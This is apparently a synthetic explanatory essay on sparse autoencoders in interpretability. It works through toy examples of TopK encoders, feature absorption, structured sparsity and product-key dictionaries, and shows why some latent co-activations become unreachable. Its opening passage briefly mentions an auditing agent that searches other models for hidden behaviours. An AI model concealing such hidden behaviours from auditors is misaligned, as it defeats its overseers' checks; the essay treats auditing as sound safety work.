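# How structural constraints on sparse dictionaries limit the features interpretability can find

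## Sparse dictionaries and the places where structure can be imposed

In the study of neural networks, a sparse dictionary is a long list of directions from which a researcher rebuilds a network's internal state, using only a few directions at a time. This internal state, called an activation, is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). An activation in a mid-sized language model may have 4,096 numbers, most of which make no sense to a human when read individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit of a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers hope that well-chosen directions are easier to read than single numbers, and that each direction stands for one concept. A concept here is something the network represents,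 whether or not a dictionary has an entry for it.

In most of these dictionaries, any few directions may appear together. Some newer ones have a structure, such as a tree or a grid, that makes certain combinations hard or impossible to represent. How much that matters depends on what people use dictionaries for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse dictionaries do worse than simple baselines when the user already knows which concept to look for, and that their strength is finding concepts nobody specified in advance. Safety researchers use them in this second way. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent that searches other models for hidden behaviours gets a list of dictionary entries active on 50 test prompts. Someone searching for unknowns cannot easily notice that an entry, or a combination of entries, could never have appeared on the list.

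### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can exceed this limit when the concepts are sparse, meaning seldom present. They trained a network to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more concepts than dimensions with overlapping directions is called superposition.

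Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A threshold can filter that out. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their interference adds up to 0.62, and the absent feature can appear to be present. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once. Interference is easier to limit in high-dimensional spaces than in the plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

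All this is proven for toy networks but is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one, for large language models. Even with superposition, a network may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some features, which no dictionary can recover, whatever its structure.

### The TopK sparse autoencoder

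If each activation is a sum of a few concept directions, then a method that explains activations as sums of a few learned directions might find the concepts. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, and separately Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns the activation into a sparse code with more entries than the activation has, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. One entry of the code is a latent, which is on or off for a given activation. The direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction is its atom. (The literature tends to say "feature" for latents, atoms and concepts alike.)

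Both of these early papers got sparsity from a penalty on the total size of the latents, the L1 penalty, which has the side effect of shrinking the latents that ought to be on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with TopK, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013): keep the $K$ largest latent scores and set the rest to zero. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ numbers and $F$ for the number of latents. A TopK SAE then computes

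$$s = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \text{TopK}(s), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $s$ holds the $F$ scores, $f$ is the sparse code and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, usually scaled to length 1, and the two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over many activations, with no sparsity penalty. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses these equations for a small model with $d = 512$ and $F = 8{,}192$. Among the larger open releases, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has SAEs with $d = 4{,}096$, about 65,000 latents and $K$ of 50 or 100. JumpReLU is an alternative to TopK that gives each latent a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. He, Wang and colleagues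 (2026) chose it for their Qwen3 SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

A toy case with $d = 3$, $F = 4$ and $K = 2$ is small enough to check by hand. Let the atoms be $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $a_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $a_4 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, let the encoder use the same four vectors, and set the offsets to zero. Let the activation be $x = (1.2, 3.0, 1.7)$.

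- Each score is the dot product of $x$ with one atom: 1.2, 3.0, 1.7 and, for the fourth, $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.7 = 2.08$.
- TopK keeps the two largest, so the code is $f = (0, 3.0, 0, 2.08)$.
- The reconstruction is $3.0\,a_2 + 2.08\,a_4 = (1.248, 3.0, 1.664)$, and the squared error is 0.0036.

The support of an activation is the set of latents active on it, here $\{2, 4\}$. Latents 2 and 4 are active on the same activation, which is called a co-activation. The equations would have allowed any other pair. A flat dictionary, like this one, scores its latents independently and lets any combination be active, up to a limit on how many.

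A flat dictionary can still get a support wrong. Suppose the second ingredient is weaker, so that the activation is $1.5\,a_2 + 2\,a_4 = (1.2, 1.5, 1.6)$. The scores are now 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0, and TopK picks latents 3 and 4. Latent 3 should be off, but it scores well because its atom overlaps with atom 4. The reconstruction is $(1.2, 0, 3.2)$, with a squared error of 4.81, although latents 2 and 4 would reconstruct the activation exactly. An offset of −0.5 on latent 3 would fix this case. Training does learn such offsets, but they make the results somewhat worse for activations where latent 3 belongs. So when a concept or a combination fails to show up in a dictionary, the dictionary's structure is only one possible cause. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists the others as the choice of representation,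 the training data and the encoding procedure.

The usual overall score for a dictionary is explained variance, the share of the variance of the activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

If the activations in a dataset have variance 10 and the reconstruction errors have variance 1.5, explained variance is 0.85. This score measures little besides reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $K = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an atom for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. The score also barely drops when a dictionary misses a rare concept. If a concept appears on one token in 100,000 and adds a squared length of 5 when it does, missing it entirely lowers explained variance in the same dataset by about 0.000005.

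### Recovering many unknowns from few measurements

At the size of the *Qwen-Scope* example, the encoder has 4,096 known numbers and some 65,000 unknowns, so infinitely many codes fit any activation exactly. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a vector from fewer measurements than unknowns when most of its entries are zero. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, maps the encoder's task onto this problem. The latent values are the unknowns, the atoms make up the measurement matrix, and the activation dimension $d$ is the number of measurements. Recovery is possible when every small group of atoms is close to perpendicular, because two different sparse codes then produce clearly different activations. The number of measurements needed grows only in proportion to $K \log(F/K)$.

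The guarantee is about what some procedure could recover. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes, it does not by itself provide a practical decoder, and finding the best sparse code is in general computationally intractable. Orthogonal matching pursuit is an approximation that takes little compute. It picks latents one at a time and removes what it has already explained before picking the next. On the activation where the toy encoder failed, it takes latent 4 first, subtracts $2\,a_4$, and is left with $(0, 1.5, 0)$, which is plainly latent 2. An SAE encoder can't do this because it makes all its choices in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues deliberately accepted this weakness because they worried that a stronger method might recover concepts that the network itself cannot read.

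Compressed sensing theory also doesn't fully apply to SAEs, because it normally assumes a known measurement matrix, whereas an SAE has to learn its atoms from the data. The atoms it learns depend on which supports the training objective penalizes least.

### Splitting and absorption

Two well-documented behaviors of flat SAEs result from that dependence. The first is feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several latents. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents. With 4,096 there were three, one responding mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the last to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. Splitting is often harmless, and the latent for encoded text was a real discovery about the model.

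Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B in which one latent seemed to reliably detect words starting with S. It did not fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its atom contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, the latent no longer had a strong effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, so the model was still using the first-letter information, which the "short" latent carried.

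Sparsity training favors absorption. Let the two concepts have perpendicular directions $u$ ("starts with S") and $v$ ("short"), each of length 1. Without absorption, the code for "short" turns on both latents at strength 1. The absorbing code uses a single atom, $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, at strength $\sqrt{2}$. This gives the same reconstruction but lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Under TopK, it frees one of the $K$ places for another latent. Because "short" always starts with S, the combined atom never adds reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. The SAE recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. As Lamsiyah and colleagues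 conclude, an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent.

### Why anyone constrains a dictionary

Absorption, where a child latent fires in place of its parent, is one reason to use a hierarchical dictionary instead of a flat one. If the architecture specifies that one latent is the parent of another, it can require the parent to be active whenever the child is, which prevents absorption.

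Structure can also reduce computation. A flat encoder scores every latent on every activation, which takes $F \times d$ multiplications, or about 268 million for 65,536 latents and 4,096 dimensions. The decoder uses only the active atoms, so with $K = 50$ it needs about 205,000, roughly 1,300 times fewer. *Qwen-Scope* trained such dictionaries for all 36 layers of one model. Nearly all the arithmetic goes into computing scores that TopK then discards, so any scheme that avoids scoring each latent separately saves a great deal of computation.

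The last motive is legibility. A flat dictionary lists 65,000 entries without relating them, so anyone who wants to know which belong together must work it out afterwards. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, add that language is full of regular co-occurrence, so there is little reason to expect the underlying concepts to behave like independent coordinates. That seems right, but it doesn't determine which organisation is correct. Bricken and colleagues traced how latents in small dictionaries refine into latents in larger ones and found that they merged as well as split, in a pattern "more complex than a tree". A designer who builds in a tree is therefore assuming a structure the network may not have.

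### Four places for a constraint

Structure can enter through the encoder's scores, the allowed supports, the atoms or the training loss.

In a flat SAE, each latent's score comes from its own row of the encoder matrix. A constraint on the scores makes latents share parts of this computation. Kurochkin and colleagues' KronSAE computes two short lists of intermediate scores and forms one latent from every pair, taking one score from each list. A latent can be on only if both of its parent scores are positive. Two lists of four give sixteen latents from only eight projections.

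A constraint on the supports restricts which latents can be active together. In tree-structured dictionaries with gates, a child latent can be active only when its parent is. Switch SAEs divide the latents among several smaller dictionaries, called experts, and a router sends each activation to one expert, so the latents in the other experts stay off.

Mendoza-Smith instead constrains the atoms, letting each be non-zero at only a few positions, fixed at random before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, with seven positions per atom, the decoder had 293 times fewer learned values than a dense one and kept 84% of the language-modelling performance that the dense one recovered. This design restricts the directions the atoms can point in, but still allows any $K$ latents to be active together.

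Finally, the loss can favour some organisation while the architecture stays flat. In Matryoshka SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope 2, the loss trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes general concepts towards the innermost portion.

A gate or a router is a hard constraint because it is part of the architecture, and training cannot produce a support that it forbids. A term in the loss is a soft constraint, which penalizes a support but still allows it. Constraints on the scores are harder to classify by eye. The designer of a shared-part encoder doesn't explicitly forbid any supports, and whether some are impossible anyway depends on the arithmetic of the shared parts.

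## What it means for a co-activation to be impossible

A structured dictionary can be described by the supports it allows, meaning the sets of latents that can be non-zero together. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) defines structured sparsity this way, as a model that permits only some of the possible sets of $K$ non-zero entries. A flat dictionary, by contrast, permits every set of $K$ latents.

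Suppose five latents are numbered 1 to 5, and the active ones must be consecutive. With $K = 2$, a flat dictionary would allow all ten pairs, but this rule allows only four: $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{4,5\}$. The codes that use a given pair fill a plane in the five-dimensional space of codes (or a quarter of a plane, since latents are not negative). The rule therefore reduces the set of possible codes from ten planes to four. Such a set is called a union of subspaces. The share of pairs allowed shrinks quickly as the number of latents grows, and with 8,192 latents it would be only one in 4,096.

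### How a penalty can fix the list

Statisticians studied rules like this long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, worked on regression, where the aim is to predict an outcome from many variables while giving most of them a weight of zero. Their penalty starts from a choice of groups of variables, which may overlap, and adds up the Euclidean length of the weights in each group. Without the adjustable factors they also include, it is

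$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{G} \sqrt{\sum_{j \in G} w_j^2}.$$

If every group holds a single variable, this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and any support can appear. Larger groups can rule out some supports. Suppose variables 1 and 2 share a group and $w_1 = 1$. Raising $w_2$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the group's term from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$, whereas the L1 penalty would rise by the full 0.1. For smaller steps, the increase in the group's term becomes negligible relative to the step. A small change in $w_2$, in one direction or the other, almost always improves the fit by an amount proportional to the step, so $w_2$ will not stay at exactly zero. A variable stays at zero only if it belongs to a group whose weights are all zero. The zeros therefore form a union of groups, and the support consists of the remaining variables.

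Jenatton and colleagues get unbroken runs by using as groups every stretch that starts at either end of the row. With five variables, the support $\{2,3\}$ is possible because $\{1\}$ and $\{4,5\}$ are both groups, but $\{1,3\}$ is impossible because every group that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3. They prove that, under mild conditions, sparse solutions whose support is not allowed have probability zero. They also define the hull of a support as the smallest allowed support that contains it, so the hull of $\{1,3\}$ is $\{1,2,3\}$.

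Groups that are disjoint blocks give supports made of whole blocks, and groups drawn from a tree give supports in which every active variable's ancestors are active too. But this penalty cannot produce every list, because whenever two supports are on the list, their overlap is as well. No choice of groups gives "exactly two neighbours", for example, because $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ overlap in $\{2\}$, which has only one variable. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (Bach, Mairal and colleagues, 2013) describes a different norm for lists that contain the union of any two of their supports. It works as if each variable had a separate copy for every group it belongs to.

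These results only partly carry over to SAEs. The theorem concerns exact solutions of the regression problem, but an SAE encoder only approximates the best code, so adding such a penalty to an SAE's loss gives a soft constraint without the same guarantee. Also, each variable in regression represents something fixed, such as a gene or a point in a brain scan, whereas an SAE learns its atoms, so training under a restriction can change what the latents represent.

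### Inexpressible, unreachable and discouraged pairs

"This dictionary can't represent A together with B" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The pair may be inexpressible, meaning that no allowed support contains both latents, so a better method of finding codes would not help. Two latents in different experts of a Switch SAE are such a pair. Flat dictionaries have a mild version of this constraint, since with $K = 2$ no three latents can be active together. Even when a combination of latents is inexpressible, other atoms may still reconstruct the activation well.

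A pair of latents is unreachable if the decoder could use a code with both active but the encoder never returns one. The flat toy dictionary introduced earlier, with four latents and $K = 2$, has such a pair. The scores of latents 1, 3 and 4 were $x_1$, $x_3$ and $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_3$. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both positive, latent 4 scores at least 1.4 times the smaller of them, so latents 1 and 3 cannot be the top two. TopK encoders usually set negative scores to zero first, which rules out the remaining cases. The decoder could reconstruct the activation $(1, 0, 2)$ exactly as $a_1 + 2a_3$. But the encoder gives the four latents scores of 1, 0, 2 and 2.2, keeps latents 3 and 4, and the reconstruction is $(1.32, 0, 3.76)$, with a squared error of 3.2.

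An offset of −1.5 on latent 4 would let the pair activate together for this activation, so here the particular weights prevent it. Encoders that build scores from shared parts impose a hard constraint, because some pairs cannot activate together at any setting of the weights. Product keys, discussed later, are an example.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder consisting of one linear map and one nonlinearity must fail on some $K$-sparse codes whenever the code has more entries than the activation. This result covers practically every SAE in use, but it doesn't establish how common unreachable codes are in flat SAEs. The proof concerns the worst case, and it doesn't identify the codes or show that they occur in real data. Earlier work had found that such encoders can recover most codes under suitable random assumptions.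 *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term "amortization gap" for the loss from using a fast encoder that misses better codes.

One experiment is to freeze the decoder and replace the encoder with a slower search that solves for each code separately. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that this did not close the gap to a dictionary whose atoms were learned with that search from the start, so the atoms were the bottleneck. Training atoms alongside a weak encoder seems to leave them worse even after a good encoder replaces it.

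Finally, training may only discourage a co-activation, as in feature absorption. The architecture allows the general and specific latents to be active together, and an encoder with different weights could produce that code. Training with a different loss or different data could restore the co-activation.

### What happens to a forbidden pair

A network can still combine two concepts when a dictionary has no code for the combination. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ be the directions for "written in French" and "legal contract", and suppose a French contract produces the activation $x = 3u + 2v$. In the earlier row of five latents, with $K = 2$, latent 1 has the atom $u$ and latent 3 has the atom $v$, so the run rule forbids them from being active together. At least five things can then happen.

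The dictionary can drop one latent. The best allowed code keeps the stronger concept and gives $3u$, with a squared error of 4 out of a total squared length of 13. A person reading the latents would conclude that the text is French and not a contract. Baraniuk and colleagues' recovery algorithms drop components like this by design, repeatedly replacing the current estimate with the nearest allowed code.

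If the limit rises to $K = 3$, the code can use the hull $\{1,2,3\}$, which activates latent 2 even though its concept is absent from the input. Suppose latent 2 stands for poetry and its atom is perpendicular to the others. Activating it at a strength of 0.2 adds an error of only 0.04, far less than dropping a concept would. The code then represents the input as a slightly poetic French contract. Someone who checks strengths might ignore the poetry, but someone who collects examples of latent 2 will find contracts among the poems and may decide that the latent has two meanings. Because any positive strength satisfies the rule, a rule of this type restricts which latents are active much more than it restricts the reconstruction.

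Training can also rearrange the concepts in the row. With $K = 2$ again, suppose it puts contracts at latent 2 and poetry at latent 3. French contracts now get an exact code and the reader draws the right conclusion, but French poems are now the forbidden combination. A latent in a row has at most two neighbours, so even the best placement lets French combine with only two other concepts.

The dictionary can also duplicate a concept. If latent 4 is free, it can become a second French latent next to the contract latent, and French contracts get the support $\{3,4\}$ with no error. One French latent is then active only on contracts, and the other on the rest of the French text. The run rule caused this split, but a reader might naturally infer that the network distinguishes legal French from ordinary French.

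The last possibility is fusion, where latent 5 has the atom $(3u + 2v)/\sqrt{13}$ and reconstructs the activation alone, at a strength of about 3.61. A reader who sees a latent for French contracts may conclude that the network has a dedicated concept for them. Latents 1 and 3 stay off, so anyone using latent 3 to find contracts misses the French ones, just as with absorption. Fusion also fixes the ratio of $u$ to $v$ at 3 to 2, so an activation of $2u + 3v$, which is more contract than French, would leave a squared error of 1.92.

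Training favors whichever of these lowers the average loss most, which for rare combinations is often dropping. If one activation in 10,000 comes from a French contract, dropping the contract adds 0.0004 to the average squared error. Giving the spare latent to an unrelated concept of the same strength that appears once in 1,000 activations reduces the error by 0.004, ten times as much. A reader who sees only that the contract latent is inactive cannot tell dropping from fusion.

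### Flat dictionaries carry assumptions too

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that no SAE is neutral, even one with a flat dictionary, because each encoder works well only for concepts arranged in a certain way.

They describe the nonlinearity of an encoder as a projection. The linear part produces a vector of scores $s$, and the nonlinearity returns the nearest point to $s$ within some set $\mathcal{S}$:

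$$f = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - s\|^2.$$

For ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, $\mathcal{S}$ contains all codes without negative entries. For TopK, it contains only the non-negative codes with at most $K$ non-zero entries. In the first toy example, the scores were $(1.2, 3.0, 1.7, 2.08)$, and the nearest point with two non-zero entries is $(0, 3.0, 0, 2.08)$, because setting the two smallest scores to zero moves the vector least. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function is a shifted projection. The architecture fixes $\mathcal{S}$ before training starts. Restricting codes to a list of allowed supports is another way to shrink $\mathcal{S}$.

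Hindupur and colleagues work out what each choice assumes by looking at a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is on. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is on wherever a single weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent is on wherever its score is among the k highest. Without separate offsets for each latent, doubling the activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the receptive field is a set of pyramids that share a tip. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also assumes that they all need about the same number of latents.

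The first experiment tested the flat boundaries. The data were six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin, each standing for a concept. The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it. Any half-plane that contains the centre of an inner cluster must therefore contain the centre of at least one outer cluster. Hindupur and colleagues scored each latent by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the latent fires on most of a concept and on little else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did rather poorly on both. It still had the lowest reconstruction error at the less sparse settings, because it used two latents as coordinate axes for the whole plane, which reconstructs the points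 well without showing which cluster they came from.

A second experiment varied the dimension of the concepts, using five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had about the same total variance but spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $K$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU mostly avoided this limit by activating more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. In a TopK dictionary, $K = 32$ is therefore too small for the two highest-dimensional clusters, however well the dictionary is trained, and larger than necessary for the lowest-dimensional one.

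SpaDE, the design they propose in response, replaces the weighted sums with distances. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the code is

$$f = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|^2.$$

Sparsemax projects onto the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\lambda$ is a learned scale. With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 to three prototypes, the code is $(0.65, 0.35, 0)$. If the squared distances are instead 0.1, 1.5 and 2.0, the code is $(1, 0, 0)$. So the number of active latents varies with the activation, and each receptive field stays near its prototype. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. In the second experiment, the number of active latents nearly matched each cluster's dimension at one setting.

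SpaDE also did better on trained networks. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On DINOv2, an image model given pictures from ten classes, SpaDE had the best latents for every class and perfect ones for four, including French horns and gas pumps.

The experiments by Hindupur and colleagues support the claim that different encoders isolate different concepts, which is narrower than their conclusion that an SAE determines what can be seen at all. They studied only mutually exclusive concepts, so none of the experiments tests whether two concepts can be active together. However, they note that an encoder's nonlinearity may rule out some sets of active latents.

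*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries that represent concepts as directions from those that represent them as points. With directions, a reconstruction can extend indefinitely within a cone. SpaDE represents concepts as points, and the entries of its code sum to 1, so a reconstruction must stay between the atoms and two latents can never both be at full strength.

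Some SpaDE pairs are also unreachable. If one prototype lies exactly halfway between two others, its squared distance from any activation is the average of theirs, minus a quarter of the squared distance between the outer two. The middle prototype is therefore always closer to the activation than the farther outer one. Sparsemax switches latents on in order of closeness, so the outer two can never be active without the middle one. SpaDE thus enforces the run rule for these three latents, even though nobody built the rule in.

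## Product keys: latents scored as the sum of two parts

In SpaDE, three prototypes in a line can produce a forbidden support by accident. Product keys impose a similar restriction on nearly every pair of latents in a dictionary. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles et al., 2019) introduced them to speed up memory layers, parts of a language model that look up a few stored vectors among hundreds of thousands. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later used them as the encoder of a sparse dictionary, also mainly to save computation.

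### Searching a grid by its rows and columns

Each slot in a memory layer has a key, and the layer scores the slot by the dot product of its key with a query vector computed from the activation. Lample and colleagues build each key by joining two shorter vectors, called sub-keys, one from each of two small sets. Every pairing is a slot, so two sets of 1,024 sub-keys give 1,048,576 slots. The slots form a grid, with the first set as its rows and the second as its columns. If the query is split into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$, the slot in row $i$ and column $j$ has the score

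$$s(i,j) = q_1 \cdot c_i + q_2 \cdot c'_j = a_i + b_j.$$

The search keeps the $k$ rows with the highest $a_i$ and the $k$ columns with the highest $b_j$, computes $a_i + b_j$ for each of the $k^2$ combinations, and keeps the best $k$. These are exactly the $k$ highest-scoring slots overall, because if a slot's row is outside the best $k$, then $k$ slots in its own column outscore it. The same argument applies to columns.

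Suppose the row scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2 and the column scores are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3. With $k = 2$, the search keeps the first two rows and the first two columns. The four candidates score 3.8 at (1,1), 3.0 at (1,2), 3.3 at (2,1) and 2.5 at (2,2), so the search returns (1,1) and (2,1).

Lample and colleagues estimate that, for a million slots and a small $k$, product keys need about 1,000 times fewer operations than a full search. For a dictionary with 65,536 latents and 4,096-dimensional activations, comparing each of two sets of 256 sub-keys with the whole activation takes 2.1 million multiplications instead of 268 million, or 128 times fewer.

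Product keys also worked better than flat keys in the memory layers themselves. With 147,000 slots, the model with product keys reached a perplexity of 20.7 (lower is better), compared with 22.1 for flat keys. It used 99.6% of its slots, compared with 10.1% for flat keys. A likely reason is that hundreds of slots share each row sub-key, so the sub-key keeps receiving training signal even when most of those slots are unused. But a memory layer only has to help predict the next word, so the model can reach a low perplexity whether or not each slot has a meaning of its own.

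### Why crossing latents come along

Take two latents that share neither row nor column, say (1,1) and (2,2). Their crossing latents are at the other two corners of the rectangle, (1,2) and (2,1). All four scores come from the same two row scores and two column scores, so

$$s(1,1) + s(2,2) = a_1 + b_1 + a_2 + b_2 = s(1,2) + s(2,1).$$

Ties aside, whenever two active latents share no sub-key, at least one crossing latent is also active. Suppose TopK keeps (1,1) and (2,2) but neither crossing latent, (1,2) or (2,1). Then neither crossing latent scores higher than either kept latent. The two pairs have the same total score, so all four scores must be equal. Setting negative scores to zero doesn't change this result, because the higher-scoring crossing latent scores at least the average of the two active latents' scores, which are both positive.

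This holds for any weights and any activation, so the support $\{(1,1), (2,2)\}$ is unreachable. With $K = 2$, the two active latents must share a sub-key. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (Huang, Min et al., 2024) lists this special case, in memory layers, among the drawbacks of product keys because it limits how varied the selected slots can be.

The unwanted crossing latent is also strong. In EleutherAI's encoder, a latent's strength is its score, and the two crossing latents' scores add up to the same total as the original pair's. If both crossing latents are active, their combined strength therefore equals that of the original pair. If only one is active, the other scores no higher than the weaker of the original two, so the active one must be at least as strong as the stronger original.

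In the French contract example, French has strength 3 and "contract" has strength 2. If their latents share no sub-key and $K = 3$, the third latent has a strength of at least 3. If its atom is perpendicular to the others, it adds at least 9 to the squared error, more than twice the 4 that dropping "contract" would add. The run rule could add much less error, because its filler latent could be almost off. Training therefore strongly favors product-key dictionaries that put concepts that often combine in the same row or column, or that learn crossing atoms that are useful whenever the pair occurs.

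There is some room for this. When one row's score is far above the rest, any $K$ latents in that row can be active together, so a single row behaves like a small flat dictionary. But in a grid of 128 by 128, each latent shares a sub-key with only 254 of the other 16,383. The remaining $127^2$ are subject to the rule. As a share of all pairs that is

$$\frac{127^2}{128^2 - 1} = \frac{127}{129} \approx 98\%.$$

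These pairs can still be active together when $K$ is at least 3, but never without a crossing latent.

### How many unrelated latents fit

The restriction tightens as more unrelated concepts occur together. Suppose $r$ active latents all lie in different rows and different columns. They form $r(r-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs at least one crossing latent. No two pairs have a crossing latent in common, because a crossing latent's row and column identify the pair it belongs to. The number of active latents is therefore at least

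$$r + \frac{r(r-1)}{2} = \frac{r(r+1)}{2}.$$

Seven unrelated latents require at least 28 active latents in total, and eight require 36, so $K = 32$ allows at most seven. This limit can be reached when the best row scores and the best column scores both decrease in equal steps, because the top 28 latents then form a triangle with seven unrelated latents along its edge.

If the latent in the third-best row and fourth-best column is active, so are all twelve latents where the top three rows meet the top four columns. When the rows and columns are sorted by score, every support is therefore a staircase that starts at the best corner. With $K = 32$, the latent in the sixth-best row and sixth-best column can't be active, because that would require 36 active latents.

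In the 128 by 128 grid, $K = 2$ allows about 1.6% of the pairs that a flat dictionary allows. With $K = 3$, the three latents must lie in the same row or column or form an L-shape, which leaves about one in 2,100 of all triples.

Summing two scores also limits the possible rankings of the full set of latents. Two latents change order only where their sums tie, and each possible tie defines a hyperplane in the $2n$-dimensional space of row and column scores. There are fewer than $n^4$ such hyperplanes, and they divide the space into at most about $n^{8n}$ regions, one for each order. For $n = 128$, this allows at most about $2^{7168}$ orders, whereas 16,384 unrelated scores can come in roughly $2^{205{,}700}$ orders.

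*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) happens to show the staircase in a trained model. Its memory layer uses the search of Lample and colleagues but rewrites its own contents while the model reads. Zhao and Jones hid five six-digit numbers in a long text, asked the model for one of them, and printed the eight slots that each memory layer retrieved for every digit. The slots form a 512 by 512 grid, so dividing a slot number by 512 gives the row as the quotient and the column as the remainder. For the fifth digit, the eight slots in one layer form a staircase with steps of five, two and one. Five lie in row 108, at columns 263, 219, 307, 486 and 215, two lie in row 320, at columns 263 and 219, and the last is in row 139, at column 263.

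Only four of those eight slots held the target number. Two held pieces of other numbers, one held an unrelated phrase about running away, and one was empty. Zhao and Jones treat such misses as noise that the model averages out, which is reasonable for a memory. Additive scoring probably accounts for some of these misses, since the empty slot was in the best row. In a dictionary, an irrelevant latent like this would appear among the active concepts.

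### Heads, masked slots and richer scores

Lample and colleagues used several heads, each with its own query and sub-keys, that all read from the same table of values. Each head selects its own staircase, and they found very little overlap between the heads' selections for the same input. One head can therefore select (1,1) and another (2,2) without a crossing latent. A single head with $K = 128$ can select at most 15 latents that have no sub-key in common, while four heads that select 32 each can select at most 28.

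Another option is to give each head its own latents. Splitting 16,384 latents into four separate grids of 64 by 64 lowers the share of pairs under the rule from 98% to 24%, because latents in different grids combine freely. The split doubles the number of projections from 256 to 512, which is still far below 16,384.

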